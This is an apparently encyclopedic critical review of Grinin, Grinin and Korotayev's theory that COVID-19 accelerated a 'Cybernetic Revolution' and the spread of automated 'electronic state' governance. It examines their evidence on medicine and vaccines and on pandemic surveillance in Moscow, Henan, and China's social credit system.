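# Anton Grinin and co-authors on COVID-19, the Cybernetic Revolution and the electronic state

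## The paper and the theory behind it

Three Russian scholars, Leonid Grinin, Anton Grinin and Andrey Korotayev, use the term "Cybernetic Revolution" for a change in technology that they date from the 1950s to about the 2070s and rank beside the arrival of farming and the rise of industry. Their paper *COVID-19 pandemic as a trigger for the acceleration of the cybernetic revolution* appeared in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, online in 2021 and in volume 175 in 2022. They argued that the pandemic would bring the next wave of new technology closer and push states from offering services online towards governing largely through automated systems.

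Leonid Grinin, the first author, is a philosopher of history and sociologist who works at the Institute of Oriental Studies of the Russian Academy of Sciences and at HSE University in Moscow. He studies how to divide history into periods, how states evolve and how economies move in cycles. He has more than 470 publications, according to his profile page, *Grinin, Leonid*. Anton Grinin has a doctorate in biology and studies technological trends and their future at Lomonosov Moscow State University. His early publications include a 2010 comparison of salt tolerance in varieties of Indian mustard. Korotayev works at the same two Moscow institutions as Leonid Grinin and builds mathematical models of population growth and political instability.

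All three signed the paper, so its views belong to the group, not to Anton Grinin alone. Leonid Grinin had published on the underlying theory under his own name by 2007, before the collaboration began. When HSE University publicised the paper in *COVID-19 Pandemic Brought Humanity Closer to the Next Stage of Technological Revolution*, the author it quoted was Korotayev.

Grinin and his co-authors ask two questions. The first is how the pandemic could change the timing and direction of the coming technological wave. The second is how the pandemic affects the growth of what they call socio-technical self-regulating systems (SSSs), and how these systems might in turn change people's behaviour and lead to an "electronic state", or e-state. SSSs are automated systems that do administrative work, such as checking or fining, with few or no officials. The authors treat the two questions as one problem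 because, in their theory, SSSs belong to the family of machines that the technological wave will spread through the whole economy.

### Three versions of the text

The argument exists in three versions, which are easy to confuse. One is a journal article, *COVID-19 Pandemic as a Trigger for the Acceleration of the Cybernetic Revolution*. In a footnote to *Does Covid-19 Accelerate the Cybernetic Revolution...*, Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022) describe that later text as a revision of the article. The revision is free to read online and appeared in an almanac on long economic cycles. The two abstracts are almost word for word the same, except that the revised one opens with the link between such cycles and the Cybernetic Revolution.

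The more important differences come near the end. The revised text has passages on the "huge social confrontation" over compulsory vaccination in 2020–2022 and on the shortages, energy crisis and inflation that followed the lockdowns. The original article went online in 2021, so it cannot have reported on 2022. Anyone who mistook the revised text for the original would credit the authors with predicting events that they described afterwards.

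The third version is chapter 14 of *Cybernetic Revolution and Global Aging* (Springer, 2024), again by Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev. In it, they replace "self-regulating" with "self-managing", discuss the harmful side effects of anti-COVID measures at length, and cite a good deal of research from 2021 to 2023. The chapter's reference list includes the journal article twice, under 2021 and under 2022, which explains why other writers cite it under either year.

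Most of the published comment on the theory comes from people with ties to it. Leonid Grinin co-edits the almanac that carried the revised text and is editor-in-chief of the two journals in which three scholars reviewed the 2024 book. Harper's *The Cybernetic Revolution* (2026) and Komlosy's *What Could Happen in the Next One Hundred Years?* (2025) appeared in one of them. Goldstone's *Review of 'Cybernetic Revolution and Global Aging'* (2025) appeared in the other, ten years after he edited a volume on ageing with Grinin and Korotayev. The reviews are useful as summaries, and Komlosy's contains real objections, but none of them is independent scrutiny of the theory.

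### Production principles and production revolutions

The theory divides human history by how people produce what they live on. Each broad way of producing is a "production principle", and *Technological Dimension of Big History and the Cybernetic Revolution* lists four: hunter-gatherer, craft-agrarian, trade-industrial and scientific-cybernetic. The hunter-gatherer principle starts about 50,000 years ago, when, in the authors' view, social forces began to outweigh biological ones in shaping human communities. A production revolution opens each of the other three. The Agrarian Revolution began 12,000 to 10,000 years ago and ended between 5,500 and 3,000 years ago. The Industrial Revolution ran from the last third of the fifteenth century to the first third of the nineteenth, and the Cybernetic Revolution began in 1950 and should end in the 2060s or 2070s. The dates of these revolutions vary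 by some decades between works.

A revolution in this sense takes more than a single invention. Harper gives the example of the steam engine. Using it to drain British coal mines was a technological breakthrough, but using it throughout manufacturing and transport was part of a revolution because it changed the whole economy and much of society.

The authors hold that every production revolution goes through the same three phases. In the initial phase, a new sector appears with fundamentally new technologies. In the modernization phase, those technologies improve and spread, with less radical innovation. In the final phase, a second burst of innovation fully develops the new way of producing. The table lists Harper's dates for the Industrial Revolution beside the authors' dates for the Cybernetic Revolution in the revised text.

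| Phase | Industrial Revolution | Cybernetic Revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1430–1600: better navigation, engineering and early mechanization | 1950s to mid-1990s: computers and information technology |
| Modernization | 1600–1730: a complex industrial sector develops | 1990s to 2030s: existing technologies improve and spread |
| Final | 1730–1830: steam power and mechanized manufacturing | 2030s to 2070s: self-regulating systems become widespread |

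In this theory, the age of steam and cotton mills, which most people think of as the Industrial Revolution, is only its last phase. The forecast is based on an analogy with that revolution. If computers and the internet are the counterpart of Renaissance navigation and the first mechanized workshops, then the counterpart of the steam engine is still to come. The authors expect it in the 2030s, though before the pandemic they also allowed for the 2040s.

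Two completed revolutions are little evidence for a three-phase law. The pattern also depends partly on how the revolutions are dated. Many scholars, as Harper notes, start the Industrial Revolution in 1750. On that dating, the first two phases in the table fall before the revolution begins, and the pattern that is supposed to repeat this century disappears. Grinin and his co-authors have reasons for their longer chronology, and historians do argue about how far back industrialization reaches. But the dates 2030 to 2070 are extrapolated from that chronology, so they are no more certain than it is.

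The calendar speeds up, too. The Industrial Revolution took 400 years by Harper's dates, while the Cybernetic Revolution is to take about 120.

### Self-regulating systems, MANBRIC and the long wave

Grinin and colleagues took the word "cybernetic" from cybernetics, the study of how information regulates complex systems. They expect the final phase to spread self-regulating systems everywhere, and in the revised text they define these as systems that can function with minimal human involvement or none. A household example is a robot vacuum cleaner, which finds its way around the furniture while its owner is out. Harper considers a car's satellite navigation, which makes decisions about the route, only the beginnings of such a system.

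Harper also separates self-regulating systems, which control a complex process for one particular function, from self-managing ones, which can manage themselves. Komlosy uses "self-managing" for the most advanced self-regulating systems. The definition sets no threshold for "minimal", so a thermostat, which is far older than the Cybernetic Revolution, would seem to qualify. Since such systems are not new, the forecast has to be about how many there will be and how much they will decide. The authors give no figure for either that an observer in, say, 2040 could use to judge whether the final phase had arrived.

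They do name the technologies that should produce it, using the acronym MANBRIC, which stands for medical, additive (3D printing and related methods), nano-, bio-, robotic, information and cognitive technologies. The letters are ordered for ease of pronunciation, not by importance, and an earlier form, MBNRIC, left out 3D printing. They claim that these fields will converge, each supplying what the others need, until they form a single complex. In a small, everyday example, medicine and information technology combine in a wristband that takes its wearer's pulse and passes the readings to a program that looks for irregular heartbeats.

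Grinin and his co-authors already believed before COVID-19 that medicine links the other technologies in the complex. Their reasons were largely demographic. Ageing societies need more treatment, run short of workers and struggle to pay pensions, so governments have a strong interest in keeping people healthy enough to work for longer. A growing middle class in developing countries will also spend more on its health. They expect all this spending to draw the other technologies towards medical uses.

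They offer patent counts in the 2024 book as evidence of the convergence. Harper reports that patents in the MANBRIC fields rose throughout the period 1985–2020, while patents in the fields that had been prominent in 1985 fell until 2005, recovered for about a decade and then fell again. This is decent evidence that inventive effort has moved towards the technologies the authors picked, but weaker evidence that those technologies are merging, because seven fields can all grow without merging. Patents that draw on several of the fields would be a better measure of merging.

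The last part of the theory comes from economics. A Kondratieff wave, named after the Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratieff, is a cycle of roughly 50 years in which the world economy grows faster for a few decades and then more slowly. Those who believe in the waves link each upswing to a new set of leading technologies, though many economists doubt that the cycle exists. In *The Sixth K-Wave in the Light of Cybernetic Revolution, and Global Aging*, Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev combine this tradition with their own theory of production revolutions. They expect the sixth wave to merge with the final phase of the Cybernetic Revolution, which should make the upswing stronger than the one before. In the revised text, it follows that anything that changes the timing of the revolution will also change the economic wave. The pandemic argument hardly depends on this, and the authors say they will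 not mention the sixth wave often.

### How the authors reach their conclusions

In the revised text of the pandemic paper, Grinin and colleagues synthesise published work on COVID-19, most of it from 2020, and interpret it through the theory they already held. They sort the findings into five groups: the greater political and economic weight of medicine; biotechnology and vaccines; online services; robots and remote care; and a remainder that includes 3D printing and nanotechnology. Their sources include reviews from medical and engineering journals, economists' working papers, news reports and forecasts by market-research firms. They collected no data of their own, and the only calculation in the text, a chart of the share of people aged 60 and over based on United Nations projections, concerns ageing rather than the virus.

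Work of this kind can show that the use of some technology grew in 2020. To show that the pandemic accelerated this growth, the authors would also need to estimate what would have happened without it, and they do not. Their theory makes acceleration harder to show because it had already predicted a burst of innovation from the 2030s or 2040s. A burst in the 2030s would therefore fit the theory whether or not COVID-19 contributed to it.

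Komlosy, an Austrian historian who used the authors' framework in her own book on the lockdowns, concedes that the transformation might have gone ahead without the pandemic, but still agrees with the authors that the pandemic accelerated it. She is not neutral on the subject. Her review calls COVID-19 a "fairly curable mass disease" that governments and media turned into a crisis, which is hard to reconcile with the millions of people it killed. But her criticism of the authors' method is right, and it applies to the pandemic, which is a single historical event. They extrapolate from long statistical series and from their own scheme of history, and the result, she writes, is "losing sight of individual actors or single historical events".

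The Black Death of 1348–1349 might supply the missing comparison. *From Covid-19 to Zero-Gravity*, which applies Leonid Grinin's scheme to crises of this type, connects that plague with the beginning of the industrial production principle. The scheme dates this beginning to 1430, some eighty years after the plague. If a pandemic takes that long to start a production revolution, the surge in online services during 2020 is of very little use for predicting the 2030s.

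## How the pandemic was supposed to speed up technology

Grinin and colleagues argue that the pandemic speeds up technology by creating demand, because a frightened and impoverished world pays for the technologies it needs and so gets them sooner. Their flow chart starts with COVID-19, which threatens health and life and brings a recession and a halt to globalization. These create a need to develop technology faster, and meeting that need brings the final phase of the Cybernetic Revolution closer. An administrative branch of the chart leads to SSSs and the e-state.

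Grinin and his co-authors based much of their argument on the recession. They believed that COVID-19 was depressing the economy more than earlier crises had, and that suspended flights and trade put globalization at risk. They also thought another pandemic highly probable. Governments could accept the damage and wait for herd immunity, the point at which enough people are immune for the disease to stop spreading widely, or they could develop innovations against this pandemic and the next. Grinin and his co-authors found it "quite obvious" that countries would innovate, and the innovations needed were in the MANBRIC fields. They expected funding because the whole of society was affected and politicians could not wait. They also expected competition over vaccines, quicker drug approval and more open science to help.

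But a recession can also reduce funding for technology. Venture funding for AI companies fell by a third in 2020, to $15 billion, according to ABI Research's *AI VC Funding Dropped 33%*. Governments could also pay for vaccines during the emergency and stop when it ended, in which case the pandemic would have caused a spike in demand but no new wave.

### Why medicine should come first

Well before COVID-19, Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev expected medicine to lead the forthcoming Kondratieff wave because of ageing, labour shortages and pension costs. In *Forthcoming Kondratieff wave, Cybernetic Revolution, and global ageing* (2017), they expected the world to have a billion people aged 65 or over by 2030, and the number aged 80 or over to almost quadruple by 2050. They hoped better medicine would let people work ten or fifteen years longer, and expected growing pension funds and public health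 budgets to help pay for it.

Grinin and his co-authors based their forecast on the history of the cotton industry. The last phase of the Industrial Revolution began in one innovative branch of textile making, where spinners could not keep up with weavers, and the machines that solved this narrow problem led to inventions elsewhere. The authors expected medicine to play the same part in the 2030s, beginning with one or two of its own innovative fields. They expected the breakthrough to be in correcting or even modifying the human body, with artificial organs, regrown tissue and perhaps changes to the genome. Medicine can link the other technologies because they all have medical uses: robots in surgery, nanotechnology in artificial immunity, and information technology in remote treatment.

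As evidence, they showed that patent applications in medicine, pharmaceuticals and biotechnology had grown faster in East Asia since 1985 than those in computing. This shows that inventors' interest in these fields was rising, though a field that starts small can easily have a higher growth rate. Another of their reasons is harder to accept. In 2017 they held that new technology meets far fewer social, cultural and structural obstacles in medicine than in other fields, but in the revised text on the pandemic they complain that a new drug can take 15 to 20 years to win approval, at a cost that only very large companies can afford.

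### The five changes of 2020

Grinin and colleagues attribute five changes to COVID-19, and the evidence for them is uneven. The first is that governments moved funds towards health care, and some moved research funds towards medicine and biotechnology at the expense of other sciences. This supports the idea that medicine would lead, but it fits poorly with the idea that technology as a whole would speed up.

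Vaccine biotechnology is the best example of the pandemic speeding up technology. Developers brought vaccines based on new principles into use within a year, and two of them, from Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna, combined several MANBRIC fields in one product. They carry messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule with instructions for making a viral protein, inside fatty particles tens of nanometres across.

Online services also grew quickly. Grinin and his co-authors list remote medical appointments, psychological help, distance teaching and contactless biometrics, and cite an estimate that people could do 37% of jobs from home. They add that internet shopping raised demand for robots and drones. Most of this was wider use of existing technology, which in their own theory is typical of the modernization phase and not of the final one.

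The fourth change is in medical robotics, where they mostly describe possibilities. Hospitals were short of staff and doctors risked infection, so surgical robots and remote equipment "can appear useful". The fifth is in additive technologies and nanotechnology, where demand rose for 3D-printed medical supplies, protective materials and tiny carriers for drugs and vaccines.

### A narrower forecast

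Because of these changes, the authors revised their date for the start of the final phase. *The Sixth Kondratieff Wave and the Cybernetic Revolution* (Grinin and Grinin 2014) had linked that phase with the 2030s and 2040s. The 2017 paper gave a start in the 2030s as the main scenario and a start in the 2040s as the alternative. After the pandemic, the authors dropped the alternative. They also wrote that they had expected medicine's growing importance to become evident only in the late 2020s, but that COVID-19 had made it evident much sooner.

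Dropping the later decade makes the forecast more precise, but it does not show acceleration. Suppose the final phase would have started in 2032 without COVID-19 but starts in 2037 because of it. The old and new forecasts would both be correct, yet the pandemic would have delayed the revolution by five years. For a world without the pandemic, the authors give only a twenty-year range. If every year in that range had been equally likely, cutting the 2040s would bring the expected start forward by about five years. But they already favoured the 2030s, so the shift was smaller.

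If no new wave has begun by 2040, the revised date is wrong. The authors could still argue that the pandemic sped up technology, because the wave would otherwise have come even later. A better test of acceleration is whether spending and invention in the MANBRIC fields stayed above their earlier trend after the emergency ended. The claim about medicine is the easiest to refute. It is wrong if self-regulating systems spread through other parts of the economy first.

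In the abstract of the 2024 book chapter, Grinin and his co-authors also write that medicine's growing role during COVID-19 "strongly confirms" their view of it as the integrating technology. But a pandemic would have made medicine more important whether or not their theory was true. They had predicted that ageing and pensions would drive medicine's rise, so a rise caused by a virus is weak evidence for their theory.

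Korotayev, one of the three, has also sounded much less sure that the pandemic was a turning point. In an interview with IQ.HSE, his university's research magazine, he explained why global acceleration was over and why the coronavirus would not rewrite human history. According to the magazine's introduction, the slowdown has already begun and will continue long into the future, which leaves little room for a burst of technological growth in the 2030s. The two forecasts are not strictly incompatible, since growth can slow over a century and still have a burst along the way, and the 2017 paper did expect ageing to slow technology down by the century's end.

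### One forecast and what came of it

Grinin and his co-authors give few numbers for the pandemic's effect on technology. One, in a footnote, is a forecast that spending on AI in health care and pharmaceuticals would grow from $463 million in 2019 to more than $2 billion within five years. It comes from *COVID-19 Pandemic Impact*, a press release that the market-research firm ABI Research issued on 15 April 2020, about five weeks after the World Health Organization first called COVID-19 a pandemic. The release advertised a longer paper and advised sellers of AI hardware and software to target the pharmaceutical industry. It gives no forecast for a world without the pandemic, so even a perfect prediction could not show how much COVID-19 had added to spending.

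The number also depends heavily on what one counts. Six weeks later the same firm, ABI Research, published *After Capturing a Record US$2.4 Billion in 2019 AI Investments* (2020), whose title gives the sum investors put into health-care AI start-ups in 2019 alone. Investment in start-ups differs from what hospitals and drug companies spend on AI, but a reader who saw only one of the two figures would get a very different idea of the size of the field from a reader who saw only the other.

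The closest count of actual spending comes from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (2025). For *2025: The State of AI in Healthcare*, it surveyed more than 700 American health-care executives and put spending on AI at $1.4 billion in 2025, nearly three times the 2024 figure. ABI's forecast may well have come true, since it covered the whole world and Menlo's figure covers only one country. The timing fits the pandemic argument less well, because most of the growth Menlo measured came in 2025, long after the emergency.

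The money also did not go where ABI had indicated. About $600 million went to software that listens to consultations and writes the doctor's notes, and $450 million to coding and billing. Drug and biotechnology companies spent less than $50 million. Menlo invests in companies that sell such products, so it has an interest in reporting rapid growth, but it has little reason to understate what drug companies spend.

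### Did the vaccines disappoint?

Vaccines are the strongest example of acceleration that Grinin and his co-authors give, but in the revised text they call the mRNA programme an unsuccessful experiment. They write that its effectiveness was "far below expectations", that the side effects were "very serious", and that COVID-19 had "essentially removed" the usual inspection and testing procedures. They cite no study for these claims.

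The last point is wrong. Polack and colleagues (2020), in *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine*, reported a trial that randomly assigned about 43,500 people to receive the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine or a placebo. Among participants with no sign of earlier infection, 8 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group fell ill with COVID-19 a week or more after the second dose. That is an efficacy of 95%, when the US regulator had asked for at least 50%.

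Grinin and his co-authors have a point about the disappointment that came later. *Covid-19 Vaccine Effectiveness against the Omicron (B.1.1.529) Variant* (Andrews et al., 2022) compared vaccination rates among people in England who tested positive and negative. Two Pfizer doses gave 65.5% protection against symptomatic Omicron infection after two to four weeks, but only 8.8% after 25 weeks or more. This badly disappointed anyone who had expected the vaccines to end transmission. Protection against severe illness and death, the main reason for vaccinating, lasted better.

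Some side effects were serious, but they were rare. Barda and colleagues (2021), in *Safety of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine in a Nationwide Setting*, matched about 885,000 vaccinated Israelis with the same number of similar unvaccinated ones. They found 2.7 extra cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, per 100,000 people vaccinated. In a separate comparison, infection caused 11 extra cases per 100,000.

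An even larger study, *COVID-19 Vaccines and Adverse Events of Special Interest* by Faksova and colleagues (2024), covered 99 million vaccinated people in eight countries. The researchers compared the rates of 13 conditions after vaccination with the rates expected from pre-vaccine data. Myocarditis was about six times as common as expected after a second Moderna dose. After a first dose of AstraZeneca's vaccine, which does not use mRNA, they counted 69 cases of a rare clot in the veins of the brain, compared with an expected 21. This method cannot prove that the vaccine caused each case, but it is good at finding rare harms. Those it found were far too few to outweigh the benefit for most adults.

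The size of that benefit is less certain, because nobody can observe the same pandemic without vaccines. Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Global Impact of the First Year of COVID-19 Vaccination*, fitted a transmission model to deaths in 185 countries, then reran it without vaccines. They estimated that vaccination prevented 14.4 million COVID-19 deaths in its first year, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths.

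Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) reached a much lower figure in *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020–2024*, published in *JAMA Health Forum*. They combined estimates of how many people in each age group caught the virus, how often it killed them and how well vaccination protected them. They estimated that vaccination saved 2.5 million lives over four years, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million, or one life for every 5,400 doses. About 90% of those saved were 60 or older, so the case for vaccinating healthy young people is much weaker than the case for vaccinating older people. Even by this lower estimate, the programme was not a failure.

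A working vaccine developed in under a year is evidence that an emergency can speed up a technology. It supports the main argument made by Grinin and his co-authors more than their own verdict does.

### The forecast in 2025 and 2026

Whether the speed lasted is a separate question. The closest substitute for the missing comparison with a world without COVID-19 is a drug-market forecast described in *COVID-19 raised global drug spending $88 billion, report says*, published by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The forecasters expected vaccines to add $157 billion to drug spending through 2025 and disruption to subtract $68 billion. Apart from vaccines, they expected the market to look much as it had before the pandemic.

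Research budgets give the authors more support. According to BioSpace's *Undeterred by Political, Economic Headwinds, Pharma Ups R&D Investment in 2024*, drug companies raised research spending by 11.5% from 2022 to 2023, but by only 1.5% in 2024, to nearly $288 billion. These rates imply spending of roughly $254 billion in 2022, well above the $180–195 billion that ABI Research had expected for that year. The two sources may count different companies, but these figures don't suggest that pharmaceutical research collapsed after the emergency.

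The record for mRNA is mixed. American regulators approved Moderna's mRNA vaccine against RSV, a common lung infection, in 2024, and Moderna and Merck have been testing an mRNA cancer treatment in large trials. But in August 2025 the US health department announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The country with the largest drug industry was cutting its investment in the most successful technology of the COVID-19 pandemic, whereas Grinin and his co-authors had thought it obvious that countries would invest in technology against the next one.

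The biggest technological surge since the paper appeared has been in general-purpose AI. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), found that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Global corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025. Stanford HAI put private investment in the United States alone at $285.9 billion that year, about two hundred times what Menlo found American health care was spending on AI. Investment and spending are different measures, but that difference can't account for so large a gap. The surge also has causes older than the pandemic, since Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017.

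Medicine has been quick to use these systems. Menlo found that 22% of health-care organizations had adopted AI tools made for their field, while only 9% of companies in the wider economy had adopted any AI. Staff shortages were among the reasons, as Grinin and his co-authors would have predicted. Biology and computing are also becoming more closely linked. Stanford HAI describes new models in 2025 that simulate cells or interpret genomes. But Healthcare Innovation's *AI Dominates Healthcare Investment in 2025* reports that total investment in health care fell by 12% to $46.8 billion, with 46% of it going to AI companies. AI seems to be driving change in medicine more than medicine is driving change in AI.

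A pilot in Utah is much closer to what Grinin and his co-authors had in mind. In January 2026 the state and the company Doctronic announced that an AI system would renew patients' prescriptions for a list of common medicines. Physicians review the first renewals in each class of drug, and after that the system can work largely without them. It fits the co-authors' definition of a self-regulating system, and it appeared in the field they named, a few years before the date they gave. Its task is narrow, and no evidence connects it with COVID-19.

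Grinin and his co-authors could fit the AI surge into their scheme in two ways. They could place it in the modernization phase, but then the fastest-spreading technology on record appeared in a phase that is supposed to bring less radical innovation. Or they could treat it as the start of the final phase, which would then have begun before the 2030s, and with chatbots and programming tools instead of medicine.

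## From pandemic controls to the electronic state

The second half of the argument is about government. Grinin and colleagues expect socio-technical self-regulating systems (SSSs) to do much of its work with few or no officials. They name five functions for these systems (control, verification, distribution, security and rating) and leave the list open. In the 2024 chapter, Grinin et al. add identification and the issue of documents. Unlike self-regulating systems that run factories or clean floors, SSSs regulate how people behave. The authorities use them, and so may the managers of airports and other crowded places.

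Grinin and his co-authors count both face recognition and automatic fines as SSSs, although these systems differ greatly in power. A camera that recognises a face can help an official, who then decides what to do. Only a system that makes the decision itself, such as a program that also looks up the rule and imposes the fine, can replace the official.

### From online services to automated supervision

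Grinin and his co-authors use the United Nations definition of e-government: the use of information technology to make public institutions more efficient and to offer their services online. They define an e-state as a state that relies mainly on SSSs and has far fewer supervisory bodies.

A driver who pays a speeding fine on a government website is using e-government, but only the payment is online, and a police officer may still have written the fine. If a camera measures the speed, reads the number plate and triggers a fine that no officer has looked at, an SSS has done the officer's job. A country would become an e-state when it did most of its inspecting, permitting and punishing this way and had closed many of the bodies that used to do the work. Even fast growth in online services is therefore not evidence of an e-state.

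COVID-19 lockdown rules applied to whole populations, which no police force could watch, so governments turned to electronic passes, location tracking, drones, QR codes and vaccine certificates. Grinin and his co-authors regard these as prototypes of SSSs and expect authorities to delegate more and more tasks to such systems. Local governments, special control bodies and other offices between citizens and the central government would then disappear or change, and citizens would deal with the central government directly. The authors think the pandemic showed that SSSs can spread within 10 to 20 years, or by some time between the early 2030s and the early 2040s.

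The beginning of this chain is a fair description of 2020. The step from monitoring to shrinking offices is weak, because the authors give no example of a supervisory body that pandemic software replaced. Much of the monitoring was also new. Before 2020 no office checked whether people with a cough stayed at home, so automating that check didn't allow a city to close one.

### Moscow's quarantine app

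Moscow, where the authors work, built something very close to an SSS in the spring of 2020. The case shows how the mechanism works in practice, though it is not taken from their paper. The Moscow Times' *Moscow to Enforce Virus Quarantine With QR Codes, Smartphone App* (2020) reported the city's plans on 1 April. Residents would need a QR code whenever they left the house, even to walk the dog, and an app would track the movements of COVID-19 patients in isolation.

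The app, Social Monitoring, soon covered many people who had no COVID-19 diagnosis. From 21 April the mayor required anyone with symptoms of a respiratory disease, children included, to stay at home for two weeks. According to Human Rights Watch (2020), doctors had patients sign a quarantine form that obliged them, in small print, to install the app. Those who refused to sign risked forced hospitalization. The head of the city's IT department told reporters that patients had 24 hours to install it (Meduza, 2020). The app had access to the phone's location, calls, camera, network information and sensors, and city hall kept the tracking data for a year.

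At random times, the app prompted users to send a selfie immediately, to prove they had not gone out and left the phone at home. Anyone who missed a prompt automatically received a fine of 4,000 rubles, about $56. Some prompts arrived in the middle of the night. One woman was fined because she had fallen asleep in the ambulance taking her to hospital. By 20 May, about 60,000 people had installed the app and the city had issued 53,000 fines. A city official said the fines totaled 216 million rubles, or $3.1 million, according to *As Russia Lifts Lockdowns, Expanded Surveillance Network May Remain*.

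Some of the unfair fines came from software faults, such as selfies that would not send. Others came from the rules. The app kept running until ten days after the user got a certificate that the sick leave was over. To get the certificate, the user had to go to a clinic, and the app could treat that trip as a breach of quarantine.

Euronews (2020) reported that the authorities had received over 2,500 complaints and more than 200 appeals by the end of May. Alexei Nemeryuk, the mayor's deputy chief of staff, ruled out an amnesty because people could appeal. A lawyer whose group was helping over 100 people said that appeals were failing. People had to prove that they had done nothing wrong, while the authorities relied only on the app's data. City hall cancelled 468 fines for selfies requested at night, less than 1% of the total. It also cancelled the fines of Irina Karabulatova, a professor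 who had not left her bed for a year, and apologised to her, but only after her story made national headlines.

The app fits Grinin and his co-authors' definition well, since it checked and punished people with hardly any officials involved. But people still did the work around the decision. Doctors handed out the forms, technicians took the calls, and lawyers and officials dealt with the disputes.

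Orlova and Morris (2021), in *A Pandemic in the (Un)smart City*, mention a simpler control from the same spring, when Moscow blocked the transport cards of residents aged 65 and over. A blocked card needs no inspector and produces no fine, so its holder has no individual penalty to contest.

Moscow kept the data after the quarantine ended. In June 2020 Nemeryuk said that the city would delete the records from its passes and its app only after all the related lawsuits had ended, according to Meduza's *Moscow's digital permit system to delete personal data* (2020). That December, Russian media reported a leak of data on up to 300,000 people, and Human Rights Watch noted that they included Muscovites whom the city had quarantined or fined.

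### Fewer officials and official discretion

Grinin and his co-authors expect the e-state to need fewer officials, cost less to run and let the government hear from the public more quickly. They cite Chinese software as an example of a humane SSS. During the epidemic, it searched Weibo posts for signs of suicide risk and alerted volunteers, who could then step in. They also see drawbacks. Many officials may lose their jobs, and the state will become more powerful. Administration will become less flexible because it will depend on technology and on "the human factor of programmers".

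Moscow's experience supports the warning about flexibility. An inspector who visited Karabulatova would have seen within a minute that she could not leave home. The evidence on cost is less clear. A system that fines people automatically costs the city little, partly because people who are wrongly fined have to get the mistakes corrected themselves.

A state with fewer officials may leave less room for favouritism and abuse, since automated systems such as speed cameras can't be bribed, but official discretion can survive automation. In 2022, several rural banks in the Chinese province of Henan froze their customers' deposits. In June, depositors who travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money found that the health codes on their phones had turned red. A red code marked its holder as an infection risk and barred the person from trains and public places. Other depositors'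 codes turned red after they scanned a Zhengzhou code from home. The city's disciplinary commission found that officials had ordered red codes for 1,317 depositors, and it punished five officials.

Health codes were among the purest SSSs of the pandemic, because they rated people, verified their status and controlled where they went. Automation took the decision about whom to let through away from the guard at the station and gave it to whoever could change the database. In Henan these were officials in charge of epidemic control, so the authors' worry about programmers is too narrow. One order affected more than a thousand people, which no guard could have managed. That scale also made the abuse easier to expose, because the depositors could compare their phones and see the pattern.

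### The Social Credit System and the paper's figures

Grinin and his co-authors treat China's Social Credit System as the most noticeable case of SSSs that impose patterns of behaviour. They describe it as a way to control individuals, businesses and government bodies and assess their reliability. They add that many of its projects were only regional pilots, but they also mention plans to extend these countrywide. They expect SSSs to spread social ratings.

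China's social credit system has no national score for individuals. Much of it consists of files and blacklists, many of them about companies that break regulations. The best-known travel bans apply to people who have defied a court judgment, and a court puts them on the list. Specialists on China describe the system as fragmented. Rogier Creemers, in a 2018 paper that Grinin and his co-authors cite, already saw a collection of initiatives with a similar logic rather than one integrated machine, and Vincent Brussee reached a similar view in his 2023 book *Social Credit*. In the popular picture, computers use surveillance to calculate a national score for every citizen. Slavin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Factor in State and Society Transformation*, gives a version in which cameras and social media feed the scores and people with low scores may not fly or take trains.

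This matters for the theory because an SSS is supposed to work with few officials. A blacklist that judges and regulators compile is an old administrative tool with a faster way of sharing the results. Some city pilots gave residents points, so the authors were right that officials were experimenting with ratings. But the system is weak evidence that automated rating was about to spread through a whole country. To support their claim that it is used to control non-urban residents, they cite an article about the schooling of migrant workers' children.

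The authors' figures for surveillance are even weaker. They call 2020–2021 something of a turning point, and write that the use of facial recognition had risen by around 7% and might grow by another 12% by 2022. They cite the market-research firm Technavio, but its summary contains neither number. Technavio forecasts there that the market for 3D facial recognition systems will grow by about 36% a year, with adoption in health care as a main reason. The authors date the report to 2020, but Biometric Update covered it in February 2018, in *Technavio predicts global 3D facial recognition market to grow 36 percent*, so it is a sales forecast from before the pandemic and can't show what governments did during it.

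For location tracking, Grinin and his co-authors cite a "famous vpn company" that had found trackers in 42 messaging apps with at least 187 million downloads. The company is ExpressVPN, which sells privacy software. Its report, *Investigation Xoth*, covers code that collects location data from ordinary consumer apps, largely for advertising and analytics. The researchers began with apps that had known privacy problems and worked outwards, so their count doesn't measure how common trackers are among apps in general. They warn that police forces, intelligence agencies and armies increasingly obtain such data. That is a serious concern about surveillance, but an advertising tracker doesn't issue permits or fines, and it is not an SSS.

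### Russia's state services portal

Russia's national portal, Gosuslugi ("State Services"), is a better test of the forecast than a temporary app, because the government launched it in 2009, before the pandemic. Guzik (2023), in *Vse (Everyone) Online?*, followed its development from March 2020 to February 2022 through 587 news items, most of them in Russian. Russian media tend to favour the state, as Guzik points out, so the study is better evidence of what the government added than of how well it worked.

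Before COVID-19, people used the portal to pay traffic fines, book doctors, enrol children in daycare and register cars. In the spring of 2020 the government added sick notes on request and applications for a one-off payment of 10,000 rubles, about $150, for each child aged 3 to 16. Two million families applied within days. A companion app issued QR passes for travel during quarantine, and from January 2021 people could book vaccinations.

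The most SSS-like addition was the QR code, which came with the later waves. Some theatres and museums stayed open, but only for people whose code proved vaccination, recovery or a negative test. Clinics sent their data directly to the government, which placed the code in the user's account, so nobody had to apply to an official for permission.

The number of people using online government services almost doubled in the first months of the pandemic, to 51% of the population. Guzik attributes this to the portal having become an "obligatory passage point", which people had to go through to get money, medical care or permission to move about. This is good evidence for Grinin and his co-authors' view that an emergency can push citizens into direct contact with the central state.

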